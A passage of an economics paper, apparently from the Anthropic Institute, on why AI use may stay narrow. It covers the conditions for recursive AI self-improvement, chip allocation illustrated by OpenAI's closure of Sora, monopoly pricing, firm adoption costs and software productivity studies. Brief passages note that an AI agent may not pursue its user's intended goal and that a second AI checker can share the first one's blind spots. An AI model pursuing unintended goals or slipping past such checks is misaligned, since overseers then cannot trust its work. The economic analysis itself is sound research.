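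The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which sells AI, and the researchers used Claude to help with the work and the writing. They state that their views are not necessarily Anthropic's. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the range of scenarios, because the values for 2030 are assumptions and readers may mistake the middle scenario for a forecast. It is less of a reason to doubt the link between breadth and output, which anyone can check with the equations. The estimate of how much work AI can affect today also relies on data on Claude use, which covers only part of the market.

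### AI research as an exception

Automating AI research could matter more than this arithmetic implies. The research accounts for a tiny share of spending, but it produces better AI, which could then lower costs in every task where people use it. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important channels, above all research and development. According to the post, even a fairly mild change, such as more fields making advances with computing-intensive methods, could double productivity growth.

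AI research could create a feedback loop in which better training methods produce better models, and those models help researchers find the next improvements sooner. Many technologies contribute to their own improvement in this way without growing explosively. Engineers use computers to design computer chips, for instance, yet they have needed ever more research effort to keep up the pace of improvement.

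Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when such a loop would sustain itself. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when better methods let a developer train an equally capable model with half the computing power. The loop is self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and fixed computing power.

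To test for this, Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities, here the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. The condition is:

(effect of past progress on new discoveries) + (effect of AI capability on new discoveries × effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability) > 1

Suppose the left side is 0.8. When efficiency doubles, researchers make 74 percent more progress each year in absolute terms. But efficiency is now 100 percent higher, so its growth rate falls by about 13 percent and the loop dies out. If the left side is 1.2, they make about 130 percent more progress, and the growth rate rises by 15 percent. In industries from farming to semiconductors, new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. This puts the first term alone well below 1, so AI's help with research would have to make up the difference.

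Fully automating AI research would not guarantee accelerating progress. In the model in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI does all the research, and growth in software quality speeds up only if λ, the return to additional research effort, exceeds β, the rate at which further improvement becomes harder. If λ exceeds β by 0.39, software quality would have to double about 8.5 times, becoming roughly 360 times better, before its growth rate rose tenfold.

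Fast progress doesn't prove that there is a self-amplifying loop either. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a higher starting level of research productivity speeds up progress without making it self-amplifying. A loop can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. When companies share or copy improvements, the industry as a whole can have a self-amplifying loop even if no single company does.

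### How strong the loop is now

In a rough calculation from available data, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort brings an equal percentage increase in efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher on it than Claude Opus 4.7. Given the usual relation between this score and computing power, each additional point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent for the loop to sustain itself.

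To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. The two models are 16 points apart. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent a point, which is below the threshold. A gain of 15 percent a point would have made the staff more than nine times as productive.

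Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger. Even 9 percent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A twofold gain would equal only about 4 percent per point.

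The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite, but do not use, an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which Anthropic's self-reported gain would exceed. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If efficiency growth has not sped up to match, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold is higher. The calculation therefore gives a reason to doubt that the loop sustains itself today, but its inputs are too uncertain to show how close the loop is to doing so.

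Cunningham and colleagues collect several other figures that Anthropic has published about its own research. Its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. These figures show that Anthropic uses AI heavily in research, but lines of code are as much an input to research as a result of it. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety and capability report released with the model in September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. If its researchers were four times as productive and nothing else held them back, we would expect to see one. Either the researchers overestimated the gain or other parts of the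 work had become bottlenecks.

### What could hold the loop back

AI research has bottleneck tasks of its own. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and experiments took up about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If AI proposes ten times as many ideas but the company has no more chips, most of the ideas will have to wait to be tested. Many algorithmic improvements have also worked best in very large models, so better methods may not help much until developers have the computing power for such models. High-quality data and human judgment about which problems to pursue could also run short.

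These limits could make a growth spurt temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still require half as much computing power as before. Some components can also improve only so far. For example, software that uses 50 percent of a chip's potential can at most become twice as efficient.

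Korinek and colleagues likewise find that AI adds little to growth through new ideas, even though they consider research across the whole economy. In their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. They attribute this mainly to physical research tasks that AI does not automate, such as laboratory bench work. They also assume that research receives a fixed share of GDP on top of its existing trend, so when GDP is 32 percent higher, research input is too. Because ideas become harder to find, that increase would eventually enlarge the stock of ideas by only about 10 percent, and most of this gain would take decades.

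Korinek and colleagues left the AI-research loop out of their model, so this result is not evidence against it. In the model, new ideas make workers more productive but do not improve AI. The model's assumptions about AI's productivity on each task already include any gains from AI improving itself. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the innovation effect a likely lower bound.

Korinek also co-wrote *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026), which presents a growth model that does include such feedback. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the model combines the research loop with loops that run through the economy. More capable AI raises output, and higher output pays for more chips and produces more data, which make AI more capable again. The model represents the strength of all these connections in a matrix.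 The matrix's dominant eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which the loops together magnify a small increase on each round. If it is greater than 1, growth accelerates by itself.

Loops that are too weak to accelerate progress separately can therefore be strong enough together. In a simplified version of the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive, progress accelerates if the strengths of the research loop and the economic loops add up to more than 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the research loop has a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops have a combined strength of 0.5. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates. If people use AI so narrowly that it has almost no effect on output, the economic loops shrink towards zero and the research loop's 0.6 is not enough to accelerate progress, which could help to keep AI use narrow.

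But the economic loops can also work through a single company's budget. A developer that earns a great deal from a few uses can buy more chips without any visible change in GDP. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, and investors have paid for much of their spending, expecting more revenue. Narrow use would therefore weaken the loops only if it limited developers' income and investors' expectations as well as AI's effect on the economy.

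Even a self-sustaining loop might not transform the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in other work, and they think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and much of the work of making algorithms efficient. A system might become superhuman at these while improving only slowly at managing a hospital ward, where there is less data and no quick test of success. The bottleneck arithmetic would then apply again, because AI would have almost unlimited ability on only a small share of tasks.

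The narrow capabilities could also lead to broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system optimizing for better benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples and keep learning on the job. Such a model could learn the work of a hospital ward much as a new employee does. The share of work that AI could affect would rise quickly, but GDP would rise only as hospitals and other employers put these models to use.

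## Why would AI companies serve only the best-paying uses?

An AI company may refuse to run a powerful model for a hospital even if the hospital would pay more than the cost of running the chips. When customers want more inference compute than the company owns, serving the hospital means giving up what another customer would have paid for the same chip time. This opportunity cost gives a company with too few chips a reason to serve only the uses that bring in the most money per unit of computing power.

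### Who gets the chips

In an invented example, a company can supply 80 units of inference compute a day, and each unit costs $1 to run. Software firms want 50 units for coding and would pay $10 a unit. Other firms want 40 units for back-office work, such as processing invoices, and would pay $6. Schools want 100 units for tutoring and would pay $2.

The company sells 50 units for coding and the remaining 30 for back-office work. Tutoring gets nothing, although the schools would pay twice what a unit costs to run. To sell the schools a unit, the company would have to take it from back-office work and collect $2 instead of $6.

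Now suppose better software lets every task run on half the computing power. Each unit then does twice as much work, so customers will pay twice as much for it, and the three uses stay in the same order. Coding now needs 25 units, back-office work 20 and tutoring 50, which leaves 35 for tutoring after the first two are served. If demand for coding also doubles, coding needs 50 units again and tutoring gets only 10.

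| Use | Units received at first | After efficiency doubles | After coding demand doubles too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50 of 50 | 25 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| Back-office work | 30 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Tutoring | 0 of 100 | 35 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

If coding demand had grown 2.4 times, tutoring would again get nothing. So efficiency gains spread AI to low-paying uses only if they outpace growth in demand from higher-paying customers.

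Payment per unit of computing power can differ a lot from payment per customer. If a written answer sells for 5 cents and takes one second on a chip, the chip earns $180 an hour. If the chip instead spends ten minutes making a video clip that sells for $1, it earns $6 an hour. An AI company can therefore earn more per hour of chip time from a student with a short question than from a film-maker with a large budget.

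For the same reason, a shortage may push low-paying uses onto weaker models rather than shut them out. Suppose the schools could use a small model that needs a tenth of the computing power. If they thought its lessons were half as good and would pay half as much, they would offer $10 a unit, the same as the software firms. This would resemble the version of the scenario in which a few customers have the strongest systems and everyone else uses weaker ones.

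AI companies don't follow this ranking strictly. OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people, many of whom pay nothing, presumably because it expects some of them to pay later. Companies also reserve chips for research and sometimes limit a release for safety reasons. The ranking also reflects only what customers will pay, and some uses are worth far more than that to society.

The shortage was real as of March 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that all the frontier AI companies lacked enough processing power for both their research and their commercial work. By then OpenAI had decided to give up its Sora video app.

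### The Sora case

Sora was OpenAI's system for generating video from written instructions. The first model appeared in February 2024, and on 30 September 2025 OpenAI released a much better one, Sora 2, with an app in which people could put themselves and their friends into short videos and share them. In its launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI promised free use at first, within the limits of its computing power. Its only plan for charging was to eventually let people buy extra videos if demand exceeded those limits.

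Sora went to the top of Apple's download chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Downloads then fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, according to data from the analytics firm Appfigures cited in The Indian Express' *Why OpenAI is shutting down its viral AI video app Sora*. The number of users peaked at about one million and then fell to around 500,000, while the app cost OpenAI roughly $1 million a day, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. The app was mostly free to use, but it cost OpenAI $1 to $2 per user per day, or $30 to $60 a month, which is more than the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription.

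In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the company could not let "side quests" distract it and had to get productivity right, particularly for businesses. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Pivoting to a Focus on Business and Productivity Only* reported her remarks, which had been leaked to the Wall Street Journal. On 24 March OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. In a statement published in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), a spokesperson mentioned the company's focus and the growing demand for computing power.

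The Indian Express describes Sora's closure as a decision about where to use chips and staff. OpenAI wanted them for Codex, its coding assistant, and for business products, where Anthropic had pulled ahead. OpenAI also cancelled training runs for new video models, according to The Decoder. Sora's research team stayed on to work on simulating the physical world, which OpenAI hopes will help robots.

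The closure also ended an agreement with Disney, which had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for AI videos. Axios reported that no money had changed hands. Disney's $1 billion would have bought a stake in the whole company, so it is a poor measure of what OpenAI gave up by closing Sora. The app shut on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the service that let other companies build on the model.

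In October, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the model might return. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in talks with a start-up that makes AI video tools for film-makers. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora's research. It would use Sora to sell software and services. The deal had not closed, but OpenAI would take a stake in the resulting business, according to Xataka's *Hace siete meses, OpenAI mató su IA de generación de vídeo*.

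These events fit the idea that AI companies allocate computing power to the uses that bring in revenue. OpenAI moved chips from a free app that used a lot of them to products that businesses pay for. If Sora returns, it will be for professionals with budgets. The robotics research presumably earns little now, which shows that hoped-for revenue matters too.

But OpenAI might have closed Sora even if it had chips to spare. Half of Sora's users had left, it had copyright problems, and some people at OpenAI worried that low-quality videos would damage the brand. The company was also preparing for a possible stock market listing, and PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026) reports that some employees had been surprised by how many resources Sora received.

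The case is also weak evidence that the pursuit of revenue keeps AI from being transformative. Comic videos of friends were unlikely to transform the economy, while coding, which got the chips, could speed up AI research itself. A shortage removes a use from the economy only if every capable supplier ranks it too low to serve, and Google and xAI kept offering video generation after OpenAI dropped it. Xataka reports that video apps have boomed since, with Chinese ones in the lead.

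### What a seller with few rivals would charge

A company may also sell less than its chips allow. Suppose the supplier in the invented example has no rivals and must charge everyone the same price. At $6 it sells all 80 units and makes $400 a day after running costs. At $10 it sells only the 50 coding units but makes $450, so it would choose $10 and leave 30 units idle. If it could charge $10 for coding and $6 for back-office work, it would make $600 and use every chip. AI companies can charge different customers different prices to some extent by selling separate plans to consumers and businesses.

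The Lerner rule, a standard result in economics, describes the most profitable single price:

(P − MC) / P = 1 / ε

P is the price and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If a unit costs $1 to supply and the elasticity is 3, the most profitable price is $1.50. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the company sells about 30 percent as much at $1.50 as it would at $1. When customers have fewer alternatives, the elasticity is lower and the most profitable price is higher.

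AI companies often claim that they care about more than profit. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, work out what such a company should charge if it alone controls an AI system that can replace human labour in some occupation. They change the rule to:

(P − MC) / P = M / ε

M stands for the company's motives. A company that wants only profit has an M of 1, which gives the ordinary Lerner rule. Concern for the total benefit to society lowers M, and at 0 the company sells at cost. Concern for workers whose wages would fall raises M, sometimes above 1, so that a company that wants to avoid disruption starts with higher prices than one that wants only profit.

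Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to 525 American occupations, assuming AI can do each at half the cost of human labour. The table compares a company that cares only about profit with one that would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of benefit for society. The markup is the percentage added to marginal cost. The last column and the bottom row are calculated from the paper's equations.

| How the company sets its price | Markup at launch | Markup in the long run | AI output at launch, as a multiple of earlier human output |
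|---|---|---|---|
| For profit alone | about 32% | 50% | 2.5 |
| For profit and total benefit | about 15% | 20% | 4.2 |
| At cost | 0% | 0% | 7 |

Markups rise over time because human workers gradually leave the occupation and the company faces less competition from them. The same departures make a cautious company less worried about disrupting their jobs, so its extra restraint fades. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a socially minded company should price closer to cost, with a possible exception in the very short run. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

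In this model, a company that seeks only profit supplies about a third as much AI at launch as it would if it sold at cost. That is still two and a half times as much work as people did in the occupation before, so market power in the model raises the price of AI without limiting it to narrow uses.

The cost of running AI matters more. If AI cost 90 percent as much as human labour instead of half as much, the same equations imply that a profit-seeking company would supply less than a fifth of what humans produced earlier, and even a company selling at cost would supply well under half. The model also assumes that the company can buy as much computing power as it likes at a constant cost, so it leaves out the shortage that forces companies to choose between customers.

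High prices could also limit what people gain from AI that is already in wide use. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that imports AI from a foreign monopolist. Firms there pay a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee for having it at all. The usage fee makes production more expensive. The access fee makes it more expensive to run a firm, so fewer firms enter the market and customers have less variety. Their formula for the country's welfare, measured as real income, multiplies three ratios:

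welfare with AI / welfare without AI = (m₀ / m₁)^α × (F / (F + φ))^(α / (σ − 1)) × (Y₁ / Y₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the costs of making one unit without and with AI, and Y₀ and Y₁ are national income without and with it. F is what a firm pays to operate before any AI fees, φ is the access fee, α is the share of spending that goes to the sector using AI, and σ measures how readily customers switch between varieties.

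Suppose this sector receives half of all spending, σ is 3, and AI lowers unit costs by 30 percent even after the usage fee. With no access fee and no change in income, welfare rises by about 20 percent. An access fee half as large as F reduces the gain to 8 percent. If the fees paid abroad lower national income by more than about 7 percent, the country is worse off than without AI.

Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopoly AI seller typically raises its fees until firms only just prefer AI to their old methods. Every firm in the sector may still use AI, but much of the benefit goes to the seller. As firms adopt AI, the wages of displaced workers fall, which makes the old methods cheaper and limits how much the seller can charge. Athey and Scott Morton assume that AI profits leave the country, which fits countries that import AI better than the United States. They think this assumption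 may also approximate a country where few people share in those profits.

So market power could keep AI from transforming living standards even if AI were widely used. Market power can explain narrow use only where AI has a small cost advantage or the seller cannot charge different customers different prices. Even then, the seller would have to keep its price high despite new rivals, including those with open-weight models.

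### Falling prices and expensive data centres

None of these arguments accounts for how quickly the cost of AI has been falling. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of doctoral-level science questions had fallen by a factor of about 40 a year. For other tests and levels of performance, the factor ranged from 9 to 900 a year.

Those are prices per token, and newer models often generate many more tokens before they answer. If the price per token falls tenfold but the model uses five times as many tokens, the customer saves only half. Researchers, including Gundlach and co-authors (November 2025) and Zhu (August 2026), disagree about how fast the cost of completing a task is falling. Gundlach and co-authors estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

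Even that would quickly change the invented example. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the three uses would need 5, 4 and 10 units, and the company would have 61 units to spare. Coding demand would have to grow about fifteenfold to leave tutoring with nothing again. The surge in AI coding inside OpenAI in 2026 suggests that demand can grow that much for a while, but it would have to keep growing about tenfold a year to continue leaving schools with nothing.

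The fall in price applies to a fixed level of ability, while the newest models may remain expensive. A school that needs only what the best model could do two years ago will probably be able to afford it, but a hospital that needs the strongest model available still has to compete with software firms for the same chips. A chip shortage is therefore most likely to exclude uses that need the strongest models but pay little for the computing power they take.

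Companies can also respond to a shortage by building more data centres, but the cost affects which uses they serve. To serve everyone in the original example, the company would need 110 more units. Suppose each unit costs $3 a day, with $2 going to pay off the chips and the building and $1 to run them. The company would add ten units for the back offices, which pay $6, but none for the schools, which pay $2.

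Suppose the company has already built the other 100 units because it expected a surge in coding that never came. It owes the $2 per unit whether or not it uses them, so selling a unit to a school for $2 when it costs $1 to run reduces its losses. The company would therefore serve the schools rather than leave the chips idle, as long as it could do so without cutting the price for everyone else. Heavy spending on data centres gives sellers a reason to serve lower-paying customers too, especially when they have built too much. But the schools' payments would not cover the cost of replacing the chips, so the company would stop serving tutoring when they wore out unless efficiency had improved by then.

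AI companies already look for customers well beyond the software industry. They often make deals with private equity firms, hoping that the businesses those firms own will come to depend on their models and become large customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). OpenAI has such a venture to distribute its technology, reportedly valued at $10 billion before new investment. Investors' demands for a return also helped push OpenAI to drop products such as Sora. The need to recover its spending led the company to offer fewer kinds of product while trying to sell the remaining ones to many more firms.

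## Why would firms buy tools for single tasks and leave the rest unchanged?

Many firms can already buy as much AI as they want but still use it for only a few tasks. One explanation is that a tool for a single task is much easier to buy than a new way of running the business. In *Power and Prediction* (2022), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb call such a tool a point solution, because it improves one task without changing the rest of the organisation. A system solution redesigns the organisation around what the new technology makes possible.

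### One insurer, two ways to use AI

Suppose a home insurer's claims department buys an AI system that flags suspicious claims. The system costs $1 million a year and saves $1.5 million. The claims manager can pay for it out of her own budget, show a result within the year and cancel it if it disappoints, all without changing how sales and pricing work.

The same insurer could use AI to predict which houses are likely to have a burst pipe next winter, and prevent the flood instead of paying for it. This is a system solution, and it needs many changes at once. The insurer would need sensors in customers' homes and plumbers who can come the same day, and customers would accept the sensors only if their premiums fell. Sales agents who earn a percentage of each premium would then lose income. The claims department would shrink and the people who run the predictions would gain influence over pricing,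 so the project would depend on the cooperation of managers who would lose by it.

Suppose the redesign costs $4 million a year for three years and then saves $8 million a year for five. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the redesign is worth about $13 million today, compared with less than $3 million for the claims tool over the same eight years. But if there is an even chance that the redesign fails and saves nothing, its expected value drops to about $1.4 million, and the claims tool is the better choice. A manager who expects to change jobs in two years would see only the costs of the redesign.

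AI may also change who should make these decisions. In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model (*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, 2025), tools that replace skill in carrying out work always make it more valuable to be good at noticing opportunities to start or improve a process. At the insurer, the person who sees that floods are preventable may not be the person who runs claims, and a point solution leaves the same people in charge.

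### When changes pay only together

Even an insurer without office politics might reject every part of a profitable redesign if it judged each part separately. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task reduces the value of the others. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

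Suppose preventing a flood is worth $100 to the insurer and requires a prediction, a warning and a repair, each of which goes right 80 percent of the time. All three go right 51.2 percent of the time, so the service is worth $51.20 per flood. For $15, the insurer can buy a tool that makes one of the steps perfect.

| Steps made perfect | Value of the service | Gain over no tools | Cost of the tools |
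|---|---|---|---|
| None | $51.20 | – | – |
| One | $64.00 | $12.80 | $15 |
| Two | $80.00 | $28.80 | $30 |
| Three | $100.00 | $48.80 | $45 |

A firm can lose money if it buys one or two tools but profit if it buys all three. Gans and Goldfarb add that automating one task lets a worker spend more time on the others and do them better, so the value of automating a task also depends on the worker's other tasks. They conclude that firms may have to automate several tasks at once, and that adoption can come in jumps even if AI improves smoothly.

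The order of the tasks matters too. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), automating a step is worth more if AI can also do the steps next to it. If AI can do the second and fourth steps of a process but not the third, people have to take the work back for the third and then hand it over again. Firms therefore see returns only once AI can handle a longer run of steps.

This obstacle can disappear quickly. If each tool in the example cost $12 instead of $15, the insurer would buy the first one even by itself. The second would then add $16 in value and the third $20, so it would buy those as well. A firm could make almost no use of AI for years and then adopt it widely after a modest fall in price.

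### The cost of rebuilding

Redesigning a firm also takes time, and money beyond the price of the AI. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) lists managerial know-how, restructuring and new processes among the investments firms often need to make. Economists call these complementary investments because the technology is worth much less without them.

The best-known historical example is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Edison's central power station in New York opened in 1882. Electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and about half only around 1920.

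In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This point solution saved some fuel. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. But all this required a new factory, and the old ones were still usable.

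David found that growth in electric motor capacity could statistically explain about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. His account therefore supports a delay of about forty years rather than a permanent limit. Firms today may need less time, since they can change software and job descriptions more easily than buildings.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021) why such a transition can look like failure at first. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output, and it assigns ten of them to redesign its processes. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten employees have produced something valuable, but official statistics mostly don't count new processes and skills as investment. When the ten return to ordinary work and the firm produces 120 units,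 productivity seems to jump, although part of the increase is a return on the uncounted investment. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then rises in a J shape.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting such investments in computer hardware and software would have made American productivity 15.9 percent higher in 2017 than the official figure. This suggests that the uncounted investment can be large. But we can't tell from the estimate whether a firm with disappointing results from AI is in the dip or has bought something that doesn't help, because both would have the same figures for the first few years.

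### Fitting a general model to one workplace

A firm also has to adapt a general AI system to its own work, and a small firm has little output to spread that cost over. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery considering computer vision to inspect its ingredients. Checking food quality takes up about 6 percent of a baker's work. For five bakers who each cost $48,000 a year, that comes to about $14,400 of labor a year, far less than the system would cost.

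The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply the workers' pay by the share of their time that the task takes. This gives the most the firm can save.
2. Estimate the cost of a system that does the task as accurately as the workers do, including the cost of adapting it.
3. Find the number of workers at which the saving equals the cost. Brookings calls this the minimum viable scale.

If the inspection system cost $100,000 a year, a bakery would need about 35 bakers to break even. It might need more, because this estimate assumes the bakers have something equally useful to do with the time they save. In a bakery with five bakers, the system would save less than a third of one baker's time, which is worth $14,400 only under that assumption.

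The Brookings article identifies 414 tasks in the American economy that computer vision could take over. The tasks where replacing workers made economic sense accounted for only 23 percent of the pay for this work. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Costs would have to fall to a small fraction of their current level to change these figures much, because each equal increase in the share of tasks worth automating requires another large percentage drop in cost.

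Sharing a system between firms would help more. If a thousand bakeries used the same inspection service, they could together save $14.4 million a year, which might easily cover the cost of the service. Brookings estimates that up to 88 percent of vision work, measured by pay, would be worth automating if suppliers served whole industries at competitive prices. That estimate excludes the suppliers' sales and administrative costs, which could be large if they had to persuade thousands of bakeries to buy.

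These estimates use 2022 wages and concern computer vision systems that developers had to train for each kind of task. A baker can now photograph a tray of flour and ask a general model about it in plain English, so adapting AI to simple tasks must have become much cheaper. Larger changes still require work on site. Agrawal and Gans, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026), warn that an AI's proposals may look convincing on paper but fail in production because of poor data, governance or human factors. Firms would have to run pilots, audits and tests to discover these failures.

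### The cost of checking

Once an AI system is in use, someone may have to check its output. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare instructions to an AI agent with a contract. Just as no contract can cover every situation, developers cannot fully specify an agent's goals, so its user can't be certain that it is pursuing the intended goal.

Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that checking will become the scarce input as AI gets cheaper. Computing power and accumulated data keep lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. Suppose a lawyer takes an hour to write a contract. If AI writes it instantly and she needs 15 minutes to check it, she can produce four contracts an hour. Making the AI ten times cheaper or faster would not increase that number. If checking took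 50 minutes, she would produce only 20 percent more than she did without AI.

Catalini and colleagues divide work into four zones according to these two costs. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone: a short program with good tests | Runaway Risk Zone: a long-term investment plan that an agent draws up and carries out |
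| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a leaking roof | Pure Tacit Zone: winning the trust of a new business partner |

They think this explains why early commercial AI was concentrated in chat, images and short pieces of code, where people can judge the result in seconds. This is plausible, but early models were also relatively good at these tasks, so the pattern doesn't show how much the time needed for checking mattered.

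Even if AI's work is expensive to check, firms could use AI widely without checking it. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms to do this, since a firm that uses unverified AI keeps the savings while others bear part of the risk. They also expect a shortage of people who can check AI's work. Junior lawyers, for example, learn to judge contracts by writing them, so if AI writes the contracts, there may be fewer experienced lawyers later.

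A second AI system could check the first, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may have the same blind spots. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10 percent get past both, and the second check makes people more confident without catching any more errors.

### Do the gains survive beyond the task?

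Software development is a good test of these arguments because programmers use AI heavily and record each stage of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, before the tool was widely used, and compared how their work changed.

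The table shows the effect of each kind of tool 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for others to review changes and add them to the project. The column for autonomous agents includes only what the agents themselves produced.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer supervises | Agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
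| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated |

For the three kinds of tool combined, Demirer and colleagues report 180 percent more commits but only 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that people can install. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the 30 percent includes nothing for autonomous agents, which could not publish a release themselves. Without those agents, commits still increase by about 140 percent, far more than releases.

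Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which people must turn the output of each stage into the output of the next. The data fit an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25, half the value that Korinek and colleagues use for tasks across the economy. Extra code is therefore a poor substitute for the human work that follows. If a 1 percent increase in code initially raises the next stage's output by half a percent, and the amount of human work at that stage stays the same, even unlimited code could raise its output by only 26 percent.

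The study also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have needed more time to find them.

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, perhaps at the start of a busy period, so some of the increase in output might have happened without AI. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to GitHub Pro, a subscription without AI features, and found no lasting effect. But commits rose by a lasting 23 percent after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, so some of the measured AI effect could come from the timing of adoption, though probably not most of it. The study has little information about software quality and does not cover software that companies make for internal use. Counting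 releases may also understate the gains, because some releases contain many more improvements than others.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a single software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and used 564 of those developers in their estimates. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with the output of colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

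The company reached its goal after ten months. Active developers went from an average of 21 pull requests a month to 44. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 46 percent increase to AI. Output rose by only about 12 percent when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest of the gain came with continued use. The typical pull request also nearly doubled in size, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

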